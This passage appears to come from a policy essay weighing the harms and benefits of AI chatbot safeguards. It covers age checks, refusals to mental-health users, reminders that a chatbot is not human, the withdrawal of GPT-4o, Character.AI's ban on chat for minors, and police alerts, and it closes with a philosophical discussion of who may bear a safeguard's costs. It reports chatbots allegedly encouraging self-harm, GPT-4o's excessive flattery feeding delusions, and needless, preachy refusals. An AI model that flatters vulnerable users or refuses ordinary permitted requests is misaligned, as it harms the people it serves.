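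| True age | Stopped with a cut-off of 18 | Stopped with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 61% | 99% |
| 19 | 39% | 96% |
| 25 | 2% | 50% |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | 8% |

Raising the cut-off to 25 catches nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it also stops nearly all the 19-year-olds, including those with no documents to prove their age.

Bias in the age estimates adds to this, burdening adults in some groups and leaving children in others less protected. Suppose the algorithm guesses people from one region two years too young on average. With a cut-off of 25, it would stop 20% of the 30-year-olds from that region instead of 8%. If it guessed people from another region two years too old, the share of 17-year-olds from that region who pass would rise from about 1% to 4%.

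NIST (2026) publishes a report card for each algorithm that shows both error rates separately, with results by sex and for six regions: East and West Africa, Eastern Europe, and East, South-East and South Asia. It also summarizes the variation between regions as a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A buyer should look at the separate error rates too, because an algorithm that is equally bad for everyone would get a good Gini score.

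### From a refusal to an injury

NIST's photographs show real people, but they don't capture what a person can do during a check, such as moving to better light and trying again. The chatbot tests are further from real use. A language model wrote Alexei's biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that language models tend to caricature the people they imitate. Few people give a biography before asking a question. A chatbot's memory may hold similar details, but it gathers them gradually, along with much other information. Real users might therefore see smaller differences than those measured with Alexei's biography, or larger ones if a system infers things that they never chose to mention.

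Neither chatbot study measured how refusals affected users. A person who is refused may reword the question, try another chatbot, search the web or give up, but some people have fewer of these options than others. Rewording is harder for someone with poor English, so two groups with the same refusal rate could suffer different amounts of harm. Many refusals will delay the user by only a minute, and refusing to answer an exam question about the heat from a nuclear bomb probably harms no one.

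Testing an AI model with invented user biographies is much like testing a car with crash-test dummies. A company can compare designs cheaply before anyone gets hurt, but the tests miss the kinds of people nobody thought to represent. NHTSA's engineers could use the force on a dummy's neck to calculate a probability of death, but AI developers have no comparable way to estimate how many people are harmed when refusals rise from 38% to 46%.

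## What users and incidents show about AI safeguards in use

To learn how refusals affect people, Tang and colleagues surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 Americans who use chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had encountered refusals while doing so. They then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users at length. They counted a reply as a refusal if the chatbot declined to engage in the way the user expected, even by politely changing the subject.

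### Refusals and crisis messages

Some of the refusals were plain mistakes. One man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, though two had not when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, and he began to wonder what the company might do with what he had told it. A woman who was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual was insulted when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses for her.

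Users disagreed about whether gentle refusals are better than blunt ones. One woman felt ashamed when she got a blunt refusal, but she still preferred that kind because she could tell that something she had written had set off a safeguard. Gentler refusals mixed stock phrases into otherwise normal replies, and over time she trusted the chatbot's ordinary voice less. OpenAI's move from refusals to partial answers may therefore suit new users better than people who talk to ChatGPT every day.

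The value of a crisis message depended on what help the user could reach. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. The woman who preferred blunt refusals was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and she feared a visit from the police. Her fear has some basis, since crisis lines can trace callers and send police if staff think someone is in immediate danger.

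The professionals mostly defended referring people to human help, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's words. But one said that a bare phone number can feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and another said that a depressed person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

Tang and colleagues also asked everyone in the survey to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful". Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which were mostly complaints, so a typical refusal might have scored higher. Participants expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones (4.07 against 3.49), but these were opinions about other people's experiences, not measured outcomes.

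Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people confided in them, and to ask what someone meant before refusing. One professional suggested grading the danger as clinicians do, by asking about a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts. Users also wanted the chatbot to blame its own limits instead of the user, let them keep talking, and suggest help they could get. Most of these changes would make a refusal less painful without removing the protection. But giving local advice requires the user's location, and a clarifying question gives a dishonest user a chance to invent a better story.

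*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging picture of people who turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", never called one, and went to sleep. In all, 16% of respondents said they just went to sleep afterwards, which Ajmani and colleagues consider less good than getting help but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. A substantial number took further steps, such as contacting a professional or turning to peers. These answers suggest that an irritating conversation can end safely, but they come only from people who survived the crisis and can't show whether the helpline messages contributed to that outcome.

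Researchers have begun to directly study how often a chatbot should repeat its advice. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts how many times, up to ten, a user can turn down outside help before the chatbot stops recommending it. The study draws on clinical guidelines and expert advice that a chatbot should persist more when the danger is greater, name a specific service, and ask what is stopping the person from using it. A chatbot that only repeats the same phone number follows just part of this advice, because it never asks what is stopping the person from calling.

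The case for stricter safeguards rests mainly on deaths. A 14-year-old user of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, killed himself, and his mother said its chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself. Early in 2026 a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, they concern users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. These are allegations, but they make it hard to argue that a chatbot should keep talking however the user likes.

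Users' experiences and incidents don't show how many deaths the new safeguards prevent. OpenAI's reported 65–80% cut in unsatisfactory replies doesn't show this either, but it is a reason to expect some benefit if the company's standard for a good reply is sound. OpenAI also accepts that it has sometimes been too cautious, and in January 2026 it promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

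### Why complaints don't show how common a harm is

One believable account is enough to show that a crisis message can drive someone away from help, but collecting more accounts doesn't show how often this happens. In an invented example, 10,000 people in distress see a helpline message, which stops 200 of them from hurting themselves and makes 100 worse. If one in five of the people harmed and one in a hundred of the people helped post about it online, a researcher will find 20 complaints and two grateful posts. Judging by the posts alone, the researcher would think the message hurt ten times as many people as it helped, when it actually helped twice as many as it hurt.

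Interviews have the same weakness, because people volunteer for a study of refusals when they have something to say about them. In the survey, 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal, but this doesn't mean that about 40% of all users have.

People saved by a safeguard seldom appear in user accounts or incident reports because they usually don't know it saved them. Someone who closes the app, sleeps and feels better in the morning can't tell what they would have done after a different reply. Someone who didn't learn a suicide method because a filter blocked it may remember only that the chatbot was unhelpful.

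Complaints are likely to exaggerate the harm that safeguards do, and lawsuits the harm of not having them. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide, the family may find pages of conversation to show a court. If it refused to talk and the person then died, the family may find only a few lines and a helpline number, and may never connect them with the death.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo questioned this requirement in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their two main arguments. The first is that people who seek out a chatbot already know what it is, so they learn nothing from a reminder. The second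 is that a reminder may make isolated people feel worse by pointing out, at a bad moment, that they are not talking to a person.

In a second university release, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. For someone in that state of mind, a reminder that the chatbot isn't part of the human world might strengthen the wish. But one message can't show that a reminder had this effect, and someone could instead conclude that the young person needed a much clearer explanation that there was no other reality to go to.

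The first argument fits Tang and colleagues' interviews, in which one user felt "kind of betrayed" by a refusal despite knowing that it came from "just the machine with safety protocols". The paper is a commentary and reports no new experiment to support the second argument. Its authors think reminders can be useful in some settings and, according to Michigan State University (2026), want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

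Supporters of reminders worry more about people who gradually come to treat the software as a person. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argued that describing generative AI in human terms is inaccurate and makes its harms worse. Their argument concerns how people talk about AI, so it offers a reason to want reminders but no evidence that they work. Supporters could also reply that people who know a fact may not keep it in mind at two in the morning, which is why tobacco companies print warnings on every packet.

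Neither side has shown how reminders affect lonely users. A company could test this fairly easily by randomly varying the reminders' timing and wording, then asking users a few weeks later how lonely they felt and how much they relied on the chatbot. Until then, the best guess is probably that a clear explanation at the start does little harm. Tang and colleagues' participants asked for one, and the danger that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe is greatest in the middle of an emotional conversation.

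### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but quickly brought it back for paying customers after protests. In a livestream that October, chief executive Sam Altman said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. On January 29, 2026, the company gave about two weeks' notice before removing it for good.

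OpenAI's public explanation for retiring GPT-4o included a wish to concentrate on improving the models most people use, but didn't mention safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal safety concerns were also a reason. GPT-4o had helped bring in large numbers of daily users, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep it. By 2026, the model had few users left and faced a growing number of lawsuits, which were commercial reasons to retire it.

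GPT-4o had few users partly because OpenAI had made it hard to access. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The 0.1% who still did so each day were therefore the most determined users, and others who would have liked the model had already lost access to it.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that GPT-4o was unusually dangerous. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, and said most involved GPT-4o. However, Wu calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original, so it would have accounted for many of the cases even if it had been no worse than the rest. Its known tendency to flatter is better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made the model far too agreeable,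 and an agreeable chatbot is most likely to hurt users with delusions.

Other people say the model kept them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A former family therapist in England feared that its removal could lead to suicides.

Two studies of the protest on X show what its supporters valued. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% a dependence on it for work. Wu's larger collection came from 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each. Among the posts in that collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% the rights of users, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

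Interpretations of this distress differ. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief caused by attachment, not as a reasoned judgement that the new models were less capable, and cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety problem. On that view, the protest shows why OpenAI had to act. But Wu's figures suggest that many people also had ordinary complaints about losing a tool that worked. And grief hurts even when the attachment was unhealthy. Like a patient's withdrawal symptoms, it doesn't prove that what was taken away was good for the person, but it is a reason to make the change gradually.

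Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, came closer to measuring distress. They listed 30 occasions when companies changed or ended chatbots that people used for companionship, in half the cases for safety or legal reasons. For 19 of these, they had enough data from the chatbot's Reddit communities, about 7.1 million posts and comments in total. Software classified each post or comment by whether its language expressed states such as anxiety or suicidal thoughts. The researchers compared the 90 days before each change with the two weeks after it, and used unrelated Reddit communities to account for outside events.

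The table's first column of figures shows how much the odds of such language rose after an average change. The other two show how much larger the rise was when the change disrupted the relationship itself, for example by removing a model, and when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. A dash means there was no clear difference.

| Language in posts | Average rise | Extra rise if the change cut into the relationship | Extra rise if there was no practical help |
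|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |

If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The plausible range for that estimate runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise. Because the figures count posts rather than people, they may partly reflect contented users no longer posting and upset ones posting more. Software that looks for words typical of suicidal people may also flag someone mourning a chatbot. Do and colleagues mostly chose changes that had drawn public complaints, so changes that drew fewer complaints may have caused less distress. Even so, this is the best sign so far that withdrawals hurt people beyond a few very vocal users.

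Advance warning may reduce the harm. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that companies should give several months' notice before retiring a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophe. For GPT-4o, a longer notice period would also have given users prone to delusions more time with the model. OpenAI might have reduced that exposure by closing the model to new users first, but the users most at risk were probably among those already attached to it.

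Nobody has measured how losing GPT-4o affected its users compared with keeping it. OpenAI could have learned a good deal about this by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart. Delaying the withdrawal for some users would have been hard to defend if the company believed the model was causing deaths, but it had already left GPT-4o on sale for six months after first removing it.

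### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). These users could still read their old conversations and make videos and stories with the characters.

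The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators about what teenagers might see and how open-ended chat might affect them in general. In an interview carried by Deccan Herald, the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said of long open-ended chats, "We don't know whether they're good or bad". Futurism's *Scratch That* noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research and didn't mention the lawsuits against the company.

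The company's legal and commercial motives for the ban are hard to separate from concern for children. California had just passed a law on chatbots, and the day before the announcement senators had introduced a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. Anand also said the company saw its future in more than chat and would eventually have made the change anyway. But the ban hurt the business. Anand admitted to The Verge that teenagers spent much less time on the features they could still use, according to a copy of its report in TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*.

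SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of children affected at about two million, or 10% of 20 million users. That share was based on self-reported ages, and the company didn't know the true figure. Children who had claimed to be adults would also lose access if the new age checks identified them, as would some adults misclassified as children.

Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's decision, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the age checks would work. The known deaths make it plausible that the ban protects some children, but how many is much less clear than it was with airbags. By 1997 NHTSA could compare the death rates of children with and without a passenger airbag, while Character.AI had a few terrible cases and no estimate of how its other two million young users were doing.

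Evidence of distress comes from adults and teenagers who write about such losses online. Do and colleagues report that earlier research found the ban highly distressing for some users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which studied discussions in five Reddit communities, found that people's experience of losing a companion varied with how final the loss seemed, what they thought had caused it and how human the companion seemed. It proposes endings that direct people towards human relationships, and reports that no major company had deliberately designed one. Do and colleagues found no clear sign that changes aimed at vulnerable groups led to more distress than other changes did. But their data included few such changes, and a 14-year-old who has lost a favourite character may not post about it where researchers look.

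Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 offers an unusual chance to measure its effects, because users just under and just over the age limit are otherwise much alike. Researchers could compare the mental health of these two groups before and after November 2025. They would also need to find out where the younger users went. If many moved to chatbots with weaker safeguards, the ban could have put them in more danger while making Character.AI's own record look better.

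### Alerts to police and families

Some safeguards alert another person rather than withdrawing the chatbot and leaving the user on their own. OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts require the user's consent, and a parent has to link accounts before receiving alerts about a teenager, but reports to the police don't require anyone's agreement.

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, in February 2026 did the most to draw attention to such reports. Eight people died and about 25 were hurt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the police blamed an 18-year-old who killed herself after the attack. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police.

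About a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the account, and some wanted to contact the Canadian authorities, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Edelson is a law firm that sues OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI reported users only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it decided that this account did not meet that standard.

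O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had since relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts to the police. Reviewers now allow for the fact that someone planning violence may not mention a target, a weapon or a date to a chatbot, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these rules OpenAI would report the account it had banned. The ban, a milder step than calling the police, had not kept the killer off ChatGPT. O'Leary disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

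OpenAI may well have been wrong not to report her. But a report in June would have reached the police eight months before the attack, and nobody knows what officers could have done with it. It also matters how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about police reports but gave no figures for how many the company makes or how many prove mistaken.

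In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100 million users are planning serious violence, and an automated system flags 90 of them along with 10,000 harmless people. Under a strict rule, reviewers report 72 of the 90 dangerous users and 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones, or about seven harmless people for each dangerous one. Under a looser rule, they report 81 and 1,500. The looser rule catches nine more dangerous people but adds 1,000 mistaken reports, or about 111 for each additional dangerous person caught. A society might accept even that to prevent mass shootings, but it would need to know what happens to the 1,000 additional people mistakenly reported.

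A safeguard that reports users to the police could easily flag a novelist working on a murder scene or a teenager with a dark sense of humour. For most people reported by mistake, the result may be an embarrassing conversation on the doorstep, but it could be much worse for some, particularly people in a mental health crisis. Tang and colleagues cite media reports of families who called for help with a mentally ill relative and got police instead, with harmful results, especially for marginalised people.

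Reporting can also stop people from asking for help. A psychologist interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that when she has to act on a suicide threat, clients feel she has broken their trust and may decide to tell her nothing more. She hopes to repair the relationship afterwards, but thought an AI might be unable to do so. Another professional tells every patient at the outset what would oblige her to act. A chatbot could give the same warning, but some people with violent or suicidal thoughts would then keep them to themselves.

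There is even less evidence about alerts to families. A parent or friend who learns of the danger in time could stay with the person or remove a weapon. But an alert could also harm a gay teenager whose parents are hostile, or a child whose distress comes from violence at home. OpenAI leaves the text of the conversation out of its notices to trusted contacts, but the notice itself can still prompt an interrogation. Letting teenagers nominate another adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, would protect some of them but leave some caring parents uninformed.

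OpenAI already has people review these alerts before sending them, so it could follow up on a sample afterwards, much as NHTSA's investigators examined individual crashes. It would need to ask both the person who received the alert and the user it was about, and contact the user where a parent couldn't read the reply.

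## Whether a minority may be made to bear the cost

Even if a company could measure exactly how many people each version of a safeguard hurts, and who they are, it would still have to decide whether protecting most users justifies leaving some worse off. Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about whether harms to different people can be added up.

### The case for the lowest total

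The simplest rule is to choose whatever does the least total harm, counting everyone equally. A death is as great a loss to the person and their family whether an airbag or a steering wheel caused it, so a device that kills 87 people and saves 2,620 is well worth having.

The rule is most persuasive as a reply to anyone who would give up the safeguard to avoid harming the minority. Giving it up also harms people, who are harder to identify. If NHTSA had kept airbags off the road until they were safe for every child, more than two thousand people would probably have died by late 1997 in crashes that nobody would have connected with the decision.

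People easily overlook such victims. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015), a collection of essays, examines the identified lives effect, in which people are more inclined to help those they can identify as being at high risk than to help others who will suffer similar harm but cannot yet be identified. According to Cohen and colleagues, the effect also applies to groups, and to avoiding harm as well as giving help.

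The three editors cite the 33 miners trapped underground in Chile in August 2010. Their rescue cost an estimated $10 million to $20 million, although many mine safety measures that would have done more good for the money had never been taken. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, an essay on the same effect, describes a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations, whereas nobody sends money to the unidentified person who, going by traffic records, will be in a serious crash tomorrow.

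The effect can even appear in cost-benefit analysis. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007) shows that learning whose risk is higher can change the money value placed on reducing the risk, even though people's total expected welfare stays the same. Suppose one person in a thousand will die. If nobody knows who, each might pay a modest sum to remove the risk. If everybody knows who, that person might pay everything they own and the others nothing, so the total paid to prevent the same death would be different.

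This bias towards victims who can be named worked against airbags, but with chatbots it often favours safeguards because of lawsuits over deaths. Correcting for it means counting the unnamed victims too, both those harmed by safeguards and those harmed without them. Even after counting everyone, someone can still think it matters who the victims are and how they were harmed.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

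Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give the organs to five others does wrong, even though four more people live than otherwise would. On this view, a death an airbag causes should count for more than a death it prevents.

But the comparison with the surgeon is weak. The surgeon needs the patient's death to get the organs, whereas airbags would have saved just as many adults if no child had ever sat near the dashboard. The children's deaths were a side effect, like the deaths that vaccines and traffic cause, and most people accept some deaths of that kind.

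It is also often unclear what counts as causing a harm. Suppose an unbelted passenger dies because a carmaker weakened the airbag. The new airbag caused the death if it is compared with the old one, but only failed to prevent the death if it is compared with no airbag. As with Anthropic's biology filter, whether it caused the harm depends on what would otherwise have happened.

There is still some reason for the distinction. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, the philosopher Scanlon (2025) argues that people have strong reasons to want security, meaning justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways. Most people think a person may refuse to give up an organ, even if donating it would shorten their own life by a few years and give someone else many more. If whoever would gain more could always demand the organ, nobody could count on keeping one, including the person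 who had just received it.

Drivers similarly have reason to want to rely on equipment the law makes them buy. This justifies counting a death caused by a safeguard somewhat more heavily than other deaths, and may be the sensible part of betrayal aversion. But people who want security also want to survive a crash, so the extra weight can't be unlimited.

### Comparing people one at a time

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. In the 1998 version, people could object only on their own behalf, and each objection was compared with the strongest single objection on the other side. How many people shared an objection did not matter.

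Scanlon's main example was a technician trapped in a television transmitter and in great pain. Rescuing the technician means interrupting a match that millions are watching. Someone who adds up harms has to admit that, with enough viewers, the lost enjoyment would outweigh the pain. A contractualist compares the technician's pain with the loss to one viewer at a time, and the pain is always greater.

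For AI safeguards, this way of comparing people often favours the safeguard. A teenager whom an age check protects from encouragement to self-harm has a stronger claim than any adult who has to take a selfie, even if a hundred million adults have to take one. The comparison counts against a safeguard when the minority's loss is grave and each other user gains little. If regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human slightly helped millions of people but pushed a few isolated users into a crisis, the number of people helped would not justify the reminders.

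Comparing one person's claim with another's can't settle the airbag case, because someone on each side stands to lose their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with five swimmers stranded on one rock, one swimmer on another, and a lifeguard who can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown. A contractualist who ignores numbers might have to toss a coin, but most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

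Scanlon now regards the ban on counting numbers as a mistake. A principle has to take everyone's reasons into account, and comparing the lone swimmer with only one of the others leaves four people out. In the revised version, the lone swimmer's reason to be saved balances that of one person on the other rock. The other four people's reasons remain unbalanced, so the lone swimmer can't reasonably reject a rule that saves the five. This makes Scanlon's position on airbags close to that of people who count lives.

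Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general way to weigh unequal harms, such as how many cases of paralysis would balance one death. He also thinks that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. Viewers' enjoyment is irrelevant to whether a television station should leave a technician in agony to avoid interrupting a broadcast, but the number of viewers matters when the station schedules routine maintenance. By the same reasoning, the number of adults an age check bothers should influence how OpenAI designs the check, but perhaps not whether OpenAI protects children from serious harm. Scanlon admits that deciding what is relevant is itself a moral question, so his theory can't settle every dispute about which burdens count.

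### Priority for people who are worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that comparing individual claims often gives the right answer for the wrong reason. In one case the encyclopedia describes, a person called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each. If a doctor can either spare Blue all 100 days or spare each of the others their 10, most people would help Blue.

Parfit then changed one detail, so that everyone faces 100 days. The doctor can spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 of them. Blue still has more at stake than anyone else, but helping only Blue now seems clearly wrong. Parfit concluded that Blue's claim was strong in the first case because Blue would otherwise be much worse off than the others. On this view, harms can be added up, but they count for more when they happen to people who are already badly off.

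The people who lose most from a safeguard are not always badly off. A well-paid biologist may lose more than anyone else from Anthropic's biology filter and still be better off than most people. Parfit's view gives extra weight to losses borne by people who are already badly off, such as someone in a mental health crisis who gets a cold refusal.

However, giving priority to the worst off doesn't always favour the minority. The people a self-harm filter protects may be in as deep a crisis as those it turns away. People die whether or not cars have airbags, and although a child who dies loses more years of life than an adult, it is hard to say that the adult was better off in any other way.

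### Before and after the endangered group is known

All these comparisons become harder when nobody knows who will suffer the harm. Contractualists can judge a policy ex post, by what will happen to the people it affects, or ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. Judging ex post looks too strict, because it might require a ban on driving. In a large city, driving is almost certain to kill some careful pedestrian, who loses more than any one person would lose from a ban.

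*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante approach. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

- The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.
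- The third cures 999,000 children but fails in 1,000 known children who carry a certain gene.

Someone who cared only about one child, and had no special information about that child, would choose the second vaccine over the first. If death scores 0, full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the second vaccine gives an expected score of 9.99. The same calculation applies to every child, so the doctor can justify the choice to each family, including those whose children die. The third vaccine would kill about as many children, but the doctor couldn't offer the same justification to the families of the 1,000. Frick therefore prefers the second vaccine to the first, but the first to the third.

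The same thing can happen to a safeguard as evidence comes in. In the example of the chatbot with 100,000 users, a company that knew nothing about the minority could tell every user that the safeguard would cut their risk of harm from 2.05% to 1.15%. Once it knows who the 5,000 minority users are, it has to admit that their risk rises from 1% to 3%. Likewise, a parent who bought a car in 1993 could reasonably think that a passenger airbag made the whole family safer, but by the end of 1997 statistics showed that it made young children less safe.

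Rüger objects that, on Frick's view, a safeguard can become permissible or impermissible without itself changing. Suppose a doctor tests every child for the gene and finds that the third vaccine will fail in exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault destroys the names. Each child again has a 99.9% chance of recovery, so the vaccine is permissible on Frick's view. If someone retrieves the names before the injections start, it becomes impermissible again. Rüger thinks this makes no sense, because the vaccine will fail in the same 1,000 children either way.

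Frick's view also seems to give a company a reason not to find out whom its safeguards harm. A developer that never checks how its filter affects people with depression could keep saying that the filter improves everyone's prospects. Frick partly prevents this by excusing ignorance only when finding out would take more effort or money than anyone could fairly expect the decision-maker to spend. So on either view, a group that a developer could have identified with little effort or expense should count as known.

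A company that knows which users are in danger can warn them, exempt them or change the design, so whoever is right in this dispute, it has less excuse for doing nothing.

Ex ante contractualism has a more serious problem with large numbers. Suppose a biology filter lowers everyone's yearly risk of dying from an engineered disease by one in a million, which would save about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people each year. For someone with 40 years left to live, one year's reduction in risk is worth about 21 minutes of life. A biologist who is certain to lose a week's work to the filter therefore has a stronger claim than any one of the people it protects. A rule that compares only individual claims would require removing the filter, even though about 8,000 more people would die each year.

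Frick accepts that the theory can give the wrong answer. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on cutting other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner if there were 100 others. But if there were 1,000, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick agrees that the company should then choose the option that saves more people. Rüger replies that a theory isn't worth much if its defenders have to turn to a rival theory whenever it gives the wrong answer.

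*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualism. Judging policies by their actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, but judging them by prospects may amount to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, Bognar rejects some philosophers' proposal to use contractualism as a guide to decisions such as pandemic lockdowns. Contractualism seems more useful for finding who has a serious complaint than for deciding whether that complaint should prevail.

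### Unbelted adults and small children

The strength of a complaint also depends on whether people consented to the risk, whether they could avoid it, whether they gain anything from the safeguard, and whether they were already at a disadvantage. All four considerations apply to the choice NHTSA faced in 1997 between forceful airbags that protected unbelted adults and gentler ones that endangered fewer children.

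Consent does little to distinguish the adults from the children in the airbag case. Few adults had agreed to the risk, since it had become hard to buy a new car without airbags, and children can't consent. Parents could have accepted the risk for their children only if they understood it, and most did not. Among AI safeguards, the clearest case of consent is an alert that users choose to switch on after the company has told them the alert may misread them. Clicking through a chatbot's terms of service is much weaker evidence of consent.

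The ability to avoid the risk matters more. In an example of Scanlon's, city officials have to move hazardous waste, and some of it will escape into the air. They warn everyone to stay indoors. A woman ignores the warnings, climbs a barrier to look and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks the officials did enough because they gave her a good opportunity to stay safe, which people have reason to value even if they use it badly. He doesn't think she forfeited her rights by being reckless.

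Most people would favour warning the public over moving the waste secretly, even if the warnings drew in so many curious people that more were hurt. This suggests that a harm counts for less if people had a fair chance to avoid it. Unlike small children, unbelted adults had that chance on every trip.

Whether gentler airbags are acceptable also depends on how much less an avoidable death should count. NHTSA's worst forecast implied that about nine teenagers and adults would die for each child saved. Someone who gave an unbelted adult's death half the weight of a child's would still reject gentler airbags on that forecast.

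The children also have a stronger claim than unbelted adults when we consider who gains from the safeguard. Unbelted adults benefited most from forceful airbags, so a gentler airbag would take back only part of their gain. Young children, however, had been worse off with forceful airbags from the start. They were like a farmer in an example that the encyclopedia adapts from the philosophers Rahul Kumar and Elizabeth Ashford. The farmer rejects modern life, never flies and dies when debris from a passing plane lands on the farm.

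One reply to the farmer is that everyone gains from living in a society that lets people pursue their own aims, even if some of those aims create small risks for others. Similarly, a biologist who loses from a biology filter may gain from the filters that stop cyberattacks. The reply works only if the burdens fall on different people at different times. Someone with depression, poor English and no passport can't expect the losses to even out, because they may meet more refusals, find it harder to reword a request and be unable to correct a mistaken age check.

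Existing disadvantage matters partly because new burdens add to it. It also counts in the children's favor, because they depend on adults to seat them safely. These considerations support giving the children's deaths extra weight, but they don't justify ignoring how many adults would die.

### Comparing decision rules

In the example with 100,000 users, the choice of safeguard can depend heavily on the rule the company uses. Suppose its engineers design a softer safeguard that protects the majority less but also harms the minority less. The table compares it with the full version, with no safeguard, and with a full version that exempts the minority. The figures are the numbers of people who come to harm, with each group's rate in brackets.

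| Option | 95,000 majority users | 5,000 minority users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2,000 (2.1%) | 50 (1.0%) | 2,050 |
| Full safeguard | 1,000 (1.1%) | 150 (3.0%) | 1,150 |
| Softer safeguard | 1,300 (1.4%) | 70 (1.4%) | 1,370 |
| Full safeguard with an exemption | 1,000 (1.1%) | 50 (1.0%) | 1,050 |

The exemption has the lowest total and leaves nobody in the minority worse off than with no safeguard, so the choice is easy for a company that can offer one. Companies often can't, because they don't know who belongs to the minority or because dangerous users would lie to get the exemption. They then have to choose among the other three options.

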